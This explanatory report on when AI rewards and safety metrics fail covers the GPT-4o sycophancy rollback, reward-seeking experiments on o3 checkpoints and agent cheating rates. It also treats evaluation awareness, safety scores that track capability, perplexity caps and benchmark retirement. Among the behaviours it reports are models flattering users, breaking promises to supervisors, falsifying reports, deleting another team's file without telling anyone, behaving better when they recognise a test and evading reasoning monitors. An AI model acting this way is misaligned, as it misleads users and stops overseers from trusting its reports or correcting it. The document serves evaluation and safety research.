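OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which it rolled out on April 24 and 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it put pleasing users ahead of honesty. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

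In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a more detailed explanation published on May 2, it said the update had combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

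An invented example shows how easily that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If user approval has a weight of 20%, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training now pushes the model toward flattery, even though neither signal has changed and each may still be a fair measure of what it covers. A review of a reward specification therefore has to cover the weights as well as the signals.

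Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is uncertain how much of the problem the thumbs signal caused.

OpenAI had several chances to catch the problem before release:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Standard test sets for mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests that could block a release | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
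| Specific test for sycophancy | None in the release process |
| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |

The trial with users was weaker evidence than it seemed, because its results included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had just added to the reward. The model had been trained to earn more approval, so the rise in approval could not show whether its answers had improved.

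The expert testers came closest to identifying the problem. None of them named sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time, and several were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' unease, which it described a week later as "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, the behaviour was clear. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about a day. Removing the thumbs signal alone would not have helped users, because the released model had already learned from it. OpenAI could act quickly because it still had the older model.

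OpenAI then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations. These changes are sensible, but being willing to block a release because testers are uneasy would do more to prevent the next failure than sycophancy tests, which guard against one OpenAI already knows about.

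### Models that pursue the reward itself

GPT-4o probably learned to flatter because flattery earned approval, without representing the reward itself. A more capable model can infer that it is being graded and aim for a high grade. *Reward hacking* means exploiting flaws in the scoring. *Reward-seeking* is the broader tendency to do whatever the model expects the grader to reward. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the model behaves as intended whenever the grader rewards the right thing.

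In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to distinguish the two motives. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy read that the grader preferred one style of code while another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy read the reverse. If both copies then wrote code in the style they had read the grader preferred, the model was tracking the grader. The researchers used training documents instead of stating the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might have recognised such a prompt as a test.

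They applied the method to four saved checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more strongly. Their choices in conflicts between other authorities, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to whatever the documents said.

The same researchers then tested a choice that matters more than code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

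| Checkpoint | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before reading any of the documents, so they didn't teach it to lie. Its behavior after reading them showed that much of its dishonesty depended on what it believed the grader would reward, and that it would follow the grader over the company's leadership. A second test, on falsifying reports, gave a similar pattern.

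This evidence comes from one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks. The released o3 also had safety training that these checkpoints lacked. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have produced no reward-seeking. It's also possible that the documents did not affect the model as intended, since Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to get the method working and warn that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret.

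Rewarding a model for cheating seems to make it follow its grader's preferences more. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they could pass by editing the tests. This training raised the average shift towards the grader's preferred code style from 33 percentage points to 86 in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models had apparently learned something broader than how to do that.

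Anthropic had reported a related danger in November 2025, in work by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary, rewarding a model for overt hacking in production training made it misbehave on prompts unlike those it had trained on. A faulty coding test can therefore damage a model's conduct well outside coding. One partial remedy is *inoculation prompting*, in which the training prompt permits the hack so that the model does not learn to associate the reward with disobedience. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence that models trained this way can still generalise badly.

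Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, examines why training selects for such traits. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during training, and checks it in experiments on several training set-ups. The blog post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to explore one possible pressure, and hypothesizes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely.

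Suppose a developer has 50,000 practice runs. If all of them use one task, the model can perfect a trick that works only on that task. If the developer spreads them evenly over 50 tasks, each such trick gets only 1,000 runs of practice, but working out what the grader checks helps in all 50,000. Developers usually add variety to stop a model from relying on narrow shortcuts. If the hypothesis is right, that variety could also strengthen a tendency to work out what the grader checks, though it would strengthen a tendency to work out what users want in the same way.

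### How often current models cheat

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Its reward hacking test covers 20 models and averages the cheating rate over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a scenario in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

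| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the two OpenAI models means little, because it would appear if Sol cheated 7.5 percentage points more often in just one of the 25 scenarios. The range among Google's models is far too wide to come from a single scenario, and it shows that current training methods don't inevitably lead to frequent cheating. But the models differ in size and in much of their training, so the rates don't show which of them had a faulty reward.

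Reported cheating rates also depend on what counts as cheating and how much of it the evaluators find. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. A language model reads each run and labels the violations, but it may miss some, so AISI treats the resulting rates as lower bounds.

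### Signs that a reward needs revision

Developers can't see the true reward during training, but they can look for signs that it has stopped rising. The most direct sign is a growing disagreement between the reward model and fresh human ratings. To check for this, the developer periodically shows people two answers to the same prompt, one from the starting model and one from the current model, without saying which is which. Suppose that after 1,000 training steps the reward model predicts that people will prefer the current model's answer 65% of the time, and they prefer it 60% of the time. After 2,000 steps the reward model predicts 75%, but people prefer the current model's answer only 54% of the time.

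The initial five-point gap is not alarming. Choosing answers by an imperfect score always selects for some of the score's errors, so the proxy overstates the gain from the start. The fall from 60% to 54% is the warning sign, because people now like the answers less while the proxy still rises. A drop of that size could easily be chance with 200 ratings at each step but probably isn't with 1,000, and needing that many ratings makes such checks expensive.

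The people who give these ratings need to be independent of the reward. In the GPT-4o case, users' approval was part of both the reward and the test, and both favoured the flattering model. Experts should also read the highest-scoring answers, because training pushes the model towards them. If they reject 30 of the top 100 answers but only 10 of 100 chosen at random, the reward is misleading where it has the most influence. For code, programmers should read the patches that passed every test, as in the audits of SWE-bench.

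Drift from the initial model, measured as KL divergence, is easier to monitor because it requires no human ratings. When it grows beyond what the preference data can support, the reward model is judging answers unlike those it learned from. This limit is only a rough guide. Gao and colleagues point out that a small, well-aimed change can alter a model's behaviour greatly without increasing KL divergence much. They also note that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain, so a limit set for one method is wrong for the other. Exceeding the limit is a good reason to collect new ratings, but staying under it doesn't show that the reward is sound.

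If a model might be pursuing the reward itself, ratings of its answers may not reveal a problem. Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their test of how readily the model sides with the grader over its developers during training. A sudden rise could mean that the grader is rewarding something the developers did not intend. They have not yet shown that this would catch a fault in time, and the test takes a lot of work, since they trained 36 modified copies of each o3 checkpoint.

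### Remedies for a failing reward

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. If the true reward peaks at step 1,500, the developer keeps the model from that step. Many developers instead keep the model close to its starting point by subtracting from the reward a penalty that grows with the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues found that this worked no better than stopping early in their experiments, because the gold score at a given divergence was the same with or without the penalty, though they caution that the result may depend on their settings. Both remedies require the developer to know roughly where the peak is, and both limit further improvement without fixing the reward.

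Retraining the reward model on new outputs goes further. People compare answers from the current model, the developer fits a new reward model to their choices, and training continues with it. Gao and colleagues derive what this should achieve if the developer divides the same total distance d into k equal rounds:

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

The extra gain is βd ln k. In the earlier example, with α = 1, β = 0.4 and d = 4.48, using two rounds instead of one would raise the true reward from 1.79 to 3.03. That estimate is probably optimistic, because the formula assumes that each new reward model is as useful as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues expect it to fail beyond some number of rounds. It also implies that if every round went as far as its own peak, ten rounds would bring ten times the gain of one. Retraining also can't correct a mistake that the human raters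 share, so more thumbs-up data from the same users would not have fixed GPT-4o.

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust any answer on which they disagree. If three of them score an answer 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, a cautious developer would use the lowest score rather than the average of 0.67, so the model being trained gains little by exploiting a quirk of one or two of them. This fails when all the reward models have the same fault, which is likely if they learned from the same comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles help, including a 2023 paper with "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking" in its title.

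Changing the rubric or automatic tests during training to correct a known fault may not stop overoptimization, because training can still reward other shortcuts. For example, a developer can deduct points for length if the model pads its answers, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* reports that a length correction did not cure overoptimization and might even have made it worse. A coding test that models can edit is still worth fixing, since training will otherwise keep rewarding the edit.

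A new rubric may teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader now rewards. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour could update what a model has learned about the grader without changing its tendency to follow the grader. The rubric would then appear to succeed in every test that resembles the training. To check for this, the developer needs to test the model in situations where nothing indicates that the new rubric applies.

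Restarting from an earlier checkpoint is the only one of these remedies that removes what the model learned from the bad reward. It also discards everything useful the model has learned since, and it is possible only if the developer kept the checkpoint. OpenAI lost little by reverting GPT-4o, because the previous version was already a working product. Restarting in the middle of a long training run can mean repeating weeks of expensive computing.

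The checkpoint also has to predate the damage, and it may be hard to tell when the damage began. The early o3 checkpoint was much less sensitive to the grader than the late one, but it still broke its promise 16 percentage points more often when the documents indicated that the grader would reward doing so. Unless the developer fixes the reward before resuming training, the model is likely to learn the same behavior again.

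## When does a safety metric stop supporting a safety claim?

A developer that has repaired a faulty reward still needs evidence that the resulting model is safe to use. That evidence is usually a set of test results and an argument that connects them to a claim, for example that the model can't do an AI researcher's job. Accurate results can stop supporting the claim if the argument assumed something about the model that is no longer true.

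### Passing a dangerous-capability test

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do something that would help it, or someone using it, to cause great harm, such as breaking into a computer network. The test task is normally shorter and tidier than the real one. A model that can't do the easy version probably can't do the real one either, so a low score is reassuring as long as the testers gave the model good tools and it performed as well as it could. A high score is ambiguous because the model may still fail at the real task.

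Suppose experts think there is a 20% chance that a new model could do a junior researcher's job, and they test it on short programming tasks. A model that could do the job would pass 95% of the time, and one that couldn't would pass 10% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it could do the job drops to about 1%. Two years later, models have improved so much at these tasks that even those that couldn't do the job pass 90% of the time. A pass then raises the estimate only from 20% to 21%, so it is little evidence either way about whether the model has this dangerous capability.

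In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report published with the model in February 2026, Anthropic stated that the model had saturated most of its automated tests of AI research ability, so they no longer helped to rule out a more dangerous level of autonomy. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could let the model replace an entry-level researcher within three months.

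A survey can cover aspects of a job that a short test leaves out, but this one was weak evidence because it covered 16 people, all employed by the company that wanted to release the model. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with about one in six of Anthropic's staff disagreeing. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote that he thought the release was correct but that Anthropic's process "is breaking down". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low.

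By September, the evidence was broader but still came mostly from the developer. METR (2026) assessed the research ability of a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, relying mainly on earlier trends and on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also had ten working days to run a few tests of its own, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly.

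Anthropic also combines many benchmarks into a single index to track how fast its models improve, since a sudden acceleration could be a sign that AI is speeding up AI research. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026), the result for Claude Mythos Preview depended heavily on when the acceleration was assumed to begin. With Opus 4.5 as the starting point, growth rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. With Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast. If a company had promised extra precautions once progress doubled in speed, it would have to take them with the second starting point but not with the first.

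The uncertainty remained in Anthropic's next risk report. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. A warning threshold is not much use if evaluators still can't agree months later whether a model has crossed it.

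### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise tests, can also make tests of its conduct less reliable. For example, evaluators might give an agent a chance to falsify a report and record how often it does so. If the agent works out that it is being tested and behaves better as a result, its score is weaker evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

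In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction or hiding information from the user. Across their tests, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions, while a lack of awareness increased them. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to ordinary use.

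Test awareness can also hide a decline in safety from one model to the next. Suppose a model recognises half of its tests, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 5% of the rest. Its overall rate is 3%. Its successor also misbehaves in 3% of tests overall and 1% of those it recognises, but it recognises 80% of them. It must then misbehave in 11% of the others, since 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%. If users' requests don't look like tests, the new model is more than twice as likely to misbehave on them, although its score hasn't changed.

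OpenAI's November 2026 results for GPT-6.2 Astra are hard to interpret. The model scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. But the system card, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, reported that the model showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. A model that is more aware of being tested could match its predecessor's scores and still behave worse outside the tests, so the similar scores are weaker evidence of similar behavior. The results do not show that the model did behave worse.

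METR had raised the same concern about Claude Opus 4.6. In its review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by that model, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It mainly disagreed about how sensitive Anthropic's alignment tests were, because evaluation awareness might have weakened their results. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more.

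METR was more confident in its conclusion because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. A record of public use avoids much of the problem with artificial tests, but it only becomes available after release. It may also not reveal rare misbehaviour, or misbehaviour in settings that the public can't see, such as the developer's own research.

### METR's October 2026 review

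Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, shows how much a safety claim can depend on such tests. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to be low, up from very low in its February report. It argued that the models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment nobody knew about. It also expected its monitoring and other safeguards to prevent much of the harm that misaligned models might cause. It acknowledged as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed.

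On October 20, METR published Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

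The second criticism is more serious than the first, because a reassuring result means little if the method could not have produced an alarming one. If Anthropic's tests would have produced similar results for a more dangerous model, the results were not evidence that this model was safe.

METR based its review solely on Anthropic's internal risk report and described the review as relatively lightweight. It therefore had enough information to find gaps in the argument, but not to fill them with its own evidence. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, although it made no redactions.

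METR's main reason for agreeing will also weaken as models improve. If a model is safe mostly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, that argument may not apply to its successor, even if the successor gets identical alignment scores. Anthropic would then need better evidence about its models' behavior or its safeguards to make the same claim.

### Safety scores that track general capability

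Scores on a safety benchmark can also improve without any progress on safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) make this argument in *Safetywashing*, whose title refers to presenting general improvements in AI as improvements in safety.

The researchers start with many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge and mathematics. They use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of these scores that captures most of the differences between models. Each model's value on this combination is its capability score. The researchers then calculate how closely the models' ranking on a safety benchmark matches their ranking by capability.

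The usual formula for this rank correlation is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The table applies it to five invented models.

| Model | Capability rank | Rank on safety test A | Rank on safety test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| W | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| X | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Y | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Z | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Correlation with capability | | 0.9 | −0.3 |

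Test A's scores mostly follow the capability ranking. Ren and colleagues found similar correlations with capability for many real safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit popular misconceptions. Other benchmarks showed little correlation or a negative one. For example, more capable models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge because they had more of that knowledge.

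A safety score that correlates highly with general capability can still be accurate, and users benefit if a model repeats fewer misconceptions because it knows more. But the score is poor evidence that the developer's safety work succeeded, or that safety is improving faster than the models' ability to do harm. To support either claim, a developer could compare the model's score with the score its general capability would predict. If models of similar capability average 80% and this one scores 88%, only the extra eight points could reflect safety work.

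Training has since made even that comparison harder to interpret. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR writing in a personal capacity, points out that outsiders can't easily tell whether training taught models to game the alignment benchmarks (Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*). A model trained to game the benchmarks would score higher than its capability predicts, so under the correlation method it would appear to have made real progress on safety.

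Greater capability can also improve behavior that matters. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon cheated far less often than the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. A stronger model has less need to cheat on tasks it can finish honestly, so part of that difference might disappear on harder tasks. Evaluators could check this by giving each model tasks it can complete honestly about half the time.

### Perplexity as a limit on AI progress

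The worst clinical example, the pneumonia rule, went into use without a field test. In late 2026, by contrast, AI researchers began looking for faults in a proposed safety metric, perplexity, before anyone had adopted it. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's test data. This gives a perplexity of 2.7, equivalent to choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens each time. By the time the loss reached about 0.76, a perplexity of 2.1, OpenAI's models had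 begun to solve open problems in mathematics.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures on November 22 and proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a particular milestone. According to The Rupture Brief, neither his essay nor one OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published on November 30 included outside checks.

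Loss is a useful metric because it falls gradually instead of saturating, and developers can measure it before a model goes through reinforcement learning or reaches users. OpenAI measures it on its own unpublished code, which it keeps out of the training data. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has held up remarkably well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Loss can also reveal changes in the pace of development. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

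Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit because it leaves out much of what makes models capable, companies could easily game it, and it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

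OpenAI's models are strong evidence for the first objection. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all had a loss of about 0.904, but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining and doesn't affect the reported loss. A limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this gap for models whose developers publish their weights. Among reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did for the best open-weight models overall, with a margin of error from 35% to 75%. If the same were true of the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity could at most roughly halve the speed of progress. The real effect would probably be smaller, because companies that couldn't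 improve pretraining would put more effort into everything else. Kaplan warns that reinforcement learning "may be a more dangerous path". It can also teach models to pursue the reward itself (see the previous section).

Comparing companies is harder still. Each one measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. They may also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a file equally well, with a total loss of 270. If one divides the file into 300 tokens and the other into 250, their average losses are 0.90 and 1.08, and a rule that stops models with a loss below 1.0 would stop only the first. Reporting loss per character would correct for the difference in tokens but not for the difference in test data. A change in how OpenAI's models divide text could also distort OpenAI's own trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*,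 reports a concern that the figures might not allow for such a change, and notes that OpenAI's test set is small.

A cap would also give companies an incentive to make a model look worse at predicting text, whereas they game ordinary benchmarks to make it look better. For example, a company could stop pretraining just before the limit and teach the model the rest in a later stage that the rules didn't cover.

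Nobody knows where to set the limit. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, who said nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI can match the losses of past models with their abilities, but that doesn't show what a model with a loss of 0.70 could do.

These objections rule out loss as the only limit, which Pachocki had not proposed. Companies could still use loss to trigger extra precautions, because a very low loss is good evidence that a model is powerful, but not to clear a model as safe. A higher loss is not good evidence that a model is weak, as the case of o3 illustrates. By contrast, failing a dangerous-capability test can help to clear a model, but passing one doesn't establish that the model is dangerous.

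### Which faults can wait

CMS treats risks to patients more urgently than other faults in a measure, and the same reasoning applies to safety metrics. If a fault makes a model look safer than it is, and someone could release or use the model because of the score before the next review, waiting could lead to harm that a later correction would not undo. Waiting usually causes only delay or wasted work if the fault just makes the score less useful or makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

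| What evaluators learn | Effect on the safety claim | When to act |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes a dangerous-capability test that the claim needed it to fail | The test no longer rules out the danger | At once |
| The model behaves better when it recognises the test | The score overstates its conduct in ordinary use | At once, if the claim fails after correction |
| The developer trained the model on the test or its grader | The score may reflect practice at the test | At once |
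| The test missed misbehaviour that it should have caught | The true rate is higher than the score suggests | At once, if the misbehaviour is serious |
| The score mostly tracks general capability | The score doesn't show that safety work succeeded | Scheduled review |
| All the leading models score equally well | The score can't show which model is safer | Scheduled review |
| Faulty grading marks safe answers as dangerous | The score overstates the danger | Scheduled review |
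| The scoring method has changed | Old and new scores aren't comparable | Scheduled review, unless a fixed limit depends on the score |

Acting at once means the developer stops citing the score for that claim. The test may still be useful for something else, and the claim may still be true. For example, if a model passes a test of hacking ability, its developer can no longer argue that the model can't hack. The developer could instead argue that its safeguards prevent misuse, but it would need evidence about the safeguards.

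Evaluation awareness needs a limit of this kind because capable models probably always recognise some tests. If any sign of awareness voided a score, developers would have almost no usable tests of conduct. A better approach is to estimate how the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test, then check whether the claim still holds. In the earlier example, the second model scored 3% but misbehaved in 11% of the tests it didn't recognise. Evaluators could still claim that it misbehaves less than 15% of the time, but not less than 5%. If they can't make a reasonable estimate, they have no basis for relying on the score.

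Scheduled reviews also have to keep up with new models. CMS fully reevaluates a measure every three years, but Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and Mythos Preview two months later, on April 7. Any argument that a model is too weak to be dangerous needs a new check for each model. That check has to come before the developer's own staff start using the model, since Anthropic's risk report covers harm from internal use as well as from public release.

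## Should a failing measure be kept, revised, suspended or retired?

The main published proposal for deciding what to do with a failing AI measure comes from San Joaquin and colleagues, who describe when and how to deprecate a benchmark, meaning to stop using it on current and future models. In the earlier *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues made retirement the last of five stages in a benchmark's life, but none of their 46 quality criteria covers it, because they scored only benchmarks still in use.

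### Seven criteria and three steps

San Joaquin and colleagues give seven reasons to deprecate a benchmark:

1. Saturation: scores have come so close to the ceiling that further gains reveal little.
2. Contamination: models have memorised leaked questions or answers.
3. Statistical bias: an unbalanced mix of answers lets a model score well without the skill.
4. Annotation errors: too much of the answer key is wrong.
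5. Task obsolescence: the task no longer matters. A collection called BIG-bench, for example, gives making words out of loose letters the same weight as reasoning about causes.
6. Invalidated assumptions: the benchmark simplifies real use in a way that no longer makes sense, as the Needle-in-a-Haystack test does by asking for only one fact.
7. Semantic drift: the meaning of the task or its labels has changed. A test of offensive language from 2015 might count a word as harmless that has since become a slur.

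The proposed process has three steps. First, someone regularly tracks the benchmark's scores, reads published criticism and asks users about problems. The second step is a written report that gives the reasons, the version affected, a timetable, any replacement and advice on how to read old scores. The third is a notice, which should appear where the benchmark was first released. Catalogues should also mark the benchmark, much as journals mark a retracted paper, and people whose evaluations depend on it should be told directly.

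The type of fault largely determines whether deprecation is partial or full. Partial deprecation, which amounts to revision, suits contamination and statistical bias because developers can delete leaked questions or rebalance the answers. Obsolete tasks and invalidated assumptions usually call for full deprecation. Annotation errors can call for either. San Joaquin and colleagues cite an audit of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, that found errors in 57% of the virology questions it analysed but only 6.49% of questions overall. A developer following their rule might drop the virology questions and correct the errors in the rest.

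But thresholds are outside the framework's scope, so it doesn't settle whether a 6.49% error rate is minor. The rule also seems inadequate for leaks, since deleting questions would not have saved SWE-bench Verified.

An example notice, invented for the original SWE-bench, announces the change in May 2025, takes effect in November and directs users to SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI abandoned in February 2026. On that timetable, users would have had three months with the replacement before needing another. A real notice should therefore also set a date for checking the replacement.

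### What the AI and hospital lists leave out

The table compares the seven criteria with the grounds on which CMS can remove a hospital measure, as eCFR gives them.

| Ground for withdrawal | AI benchmark criteria | CMS hospital rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scores no longer differ | Saturation | Topped out |
| Answers have leaked | Contamination | None |
| Unbalanced test items | Statistical bias | None |
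| Wrong answers or records | Annotation errors | None; separate audits |
| The task or its basis is out of date | Obsolescence, invalidated assumptions, semantic drift | Conflict with current guidelines or practice |
| Better scores don't bring better outcomes | None | Yes |
| A better measure exists | None, though the report should name one | Yes |
| Pursuing the measure does harm | None | Yes, with immediate removal for patient harm |
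| The measure is not feasible to run | None | Yes |
| Cost outweighs benefit | None | Yes |

The hospital list has no entry for faulty records partly because CMS deals with them elsewhere. CMS can demand a sample of patient charts and compare them with what the hospital reported. The hospital needs a score of 75% to pass.

The most serious gap in the AI list is that it omits harm from pursuing the measure. A coding benchmark with new questions, correct grading and plenty of room for improvement would meet none of the seven criteria, even if training models to do well on such tasks also taught them to cheat. San Joaquin and colleagues were writing about benchmarks rather than rewards, which partly explains the omission, but developers do train models with benchmarks in mind.

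The list also omits cost. If one agent benchmark costs $50,000 per model and another ranks models in the same order for $500, there is a good case for dropping the expensive one even though nothing is wrong with it. PQA, which maintains American measures of medication use, also counts a measure's lack of use as a reason to retire it. San Joaquin and colleagues call their list non-exhaustive, so evaluators could add all of these without changing the three steps.

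The lack of any formal way to suspend a benchmark is a harder gap to fill. In one hypothetical scenario that comes close to suspension, a safety institute urgently deprecates a flawed chemistry benchmark, tells its developers afterwards, and later directs users to a corrected version.

### A decision for each fault and use

Whether to keep, revise, suspend or retire a failing measure depends on both the fault and what people use the score for. The table gives the recommended action for each combination and how quickly to take it. Asterisks mark recommendations that are inferred, with no AI case directly supporting them.

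| Fault | Ranking models | Training | Safety decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models tie | Revise the scoring, or remove; scheduled review | Remove tasks that every answer passes; before the next run* | Remove from any claim that needed a low score; at once |
| Answers have leaked | Replace the questions, or retire; before the next comparison | Remove the leaked tasks; before the next run* | Suspend if the leak makes the model look safer; at once* |
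| Grading is wrong | Revise; scheduled review, or sooner if the order could change | Suspend, then revise; at once | Suspend if dangerous answers pass; at once* |
| Pursuing the score does harm | Remove from public rankings; within weeks* | Suspend, and go back to an earlier model; at once | Suspend; at once* |
| Purpose or assumptions are out of date | Retire; scheduled review* | Revise; before the next run* | Suspend; at once* |

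Most ranking faults can wait because a wrong ranking is easy to correct. Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond from its index once the best models had saturated it, and graded scoring on ALE-Bench separated models that had tied under pass/fail scoring. Grading errors are urgent only if they affect the order of the models. Correcting Humanity's Last Exam barely changed the order, whereas the leader on SWE-bench Verified lost first place under stricter tests. The cell on harm is an inference from the pneumonia rule.

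Faults in training need faster action because the model keeps what it has learned, as the GPT-4o update showed. The evidence on wrong grading comes from Redwood Research, which trained models on tests that the models could edit.

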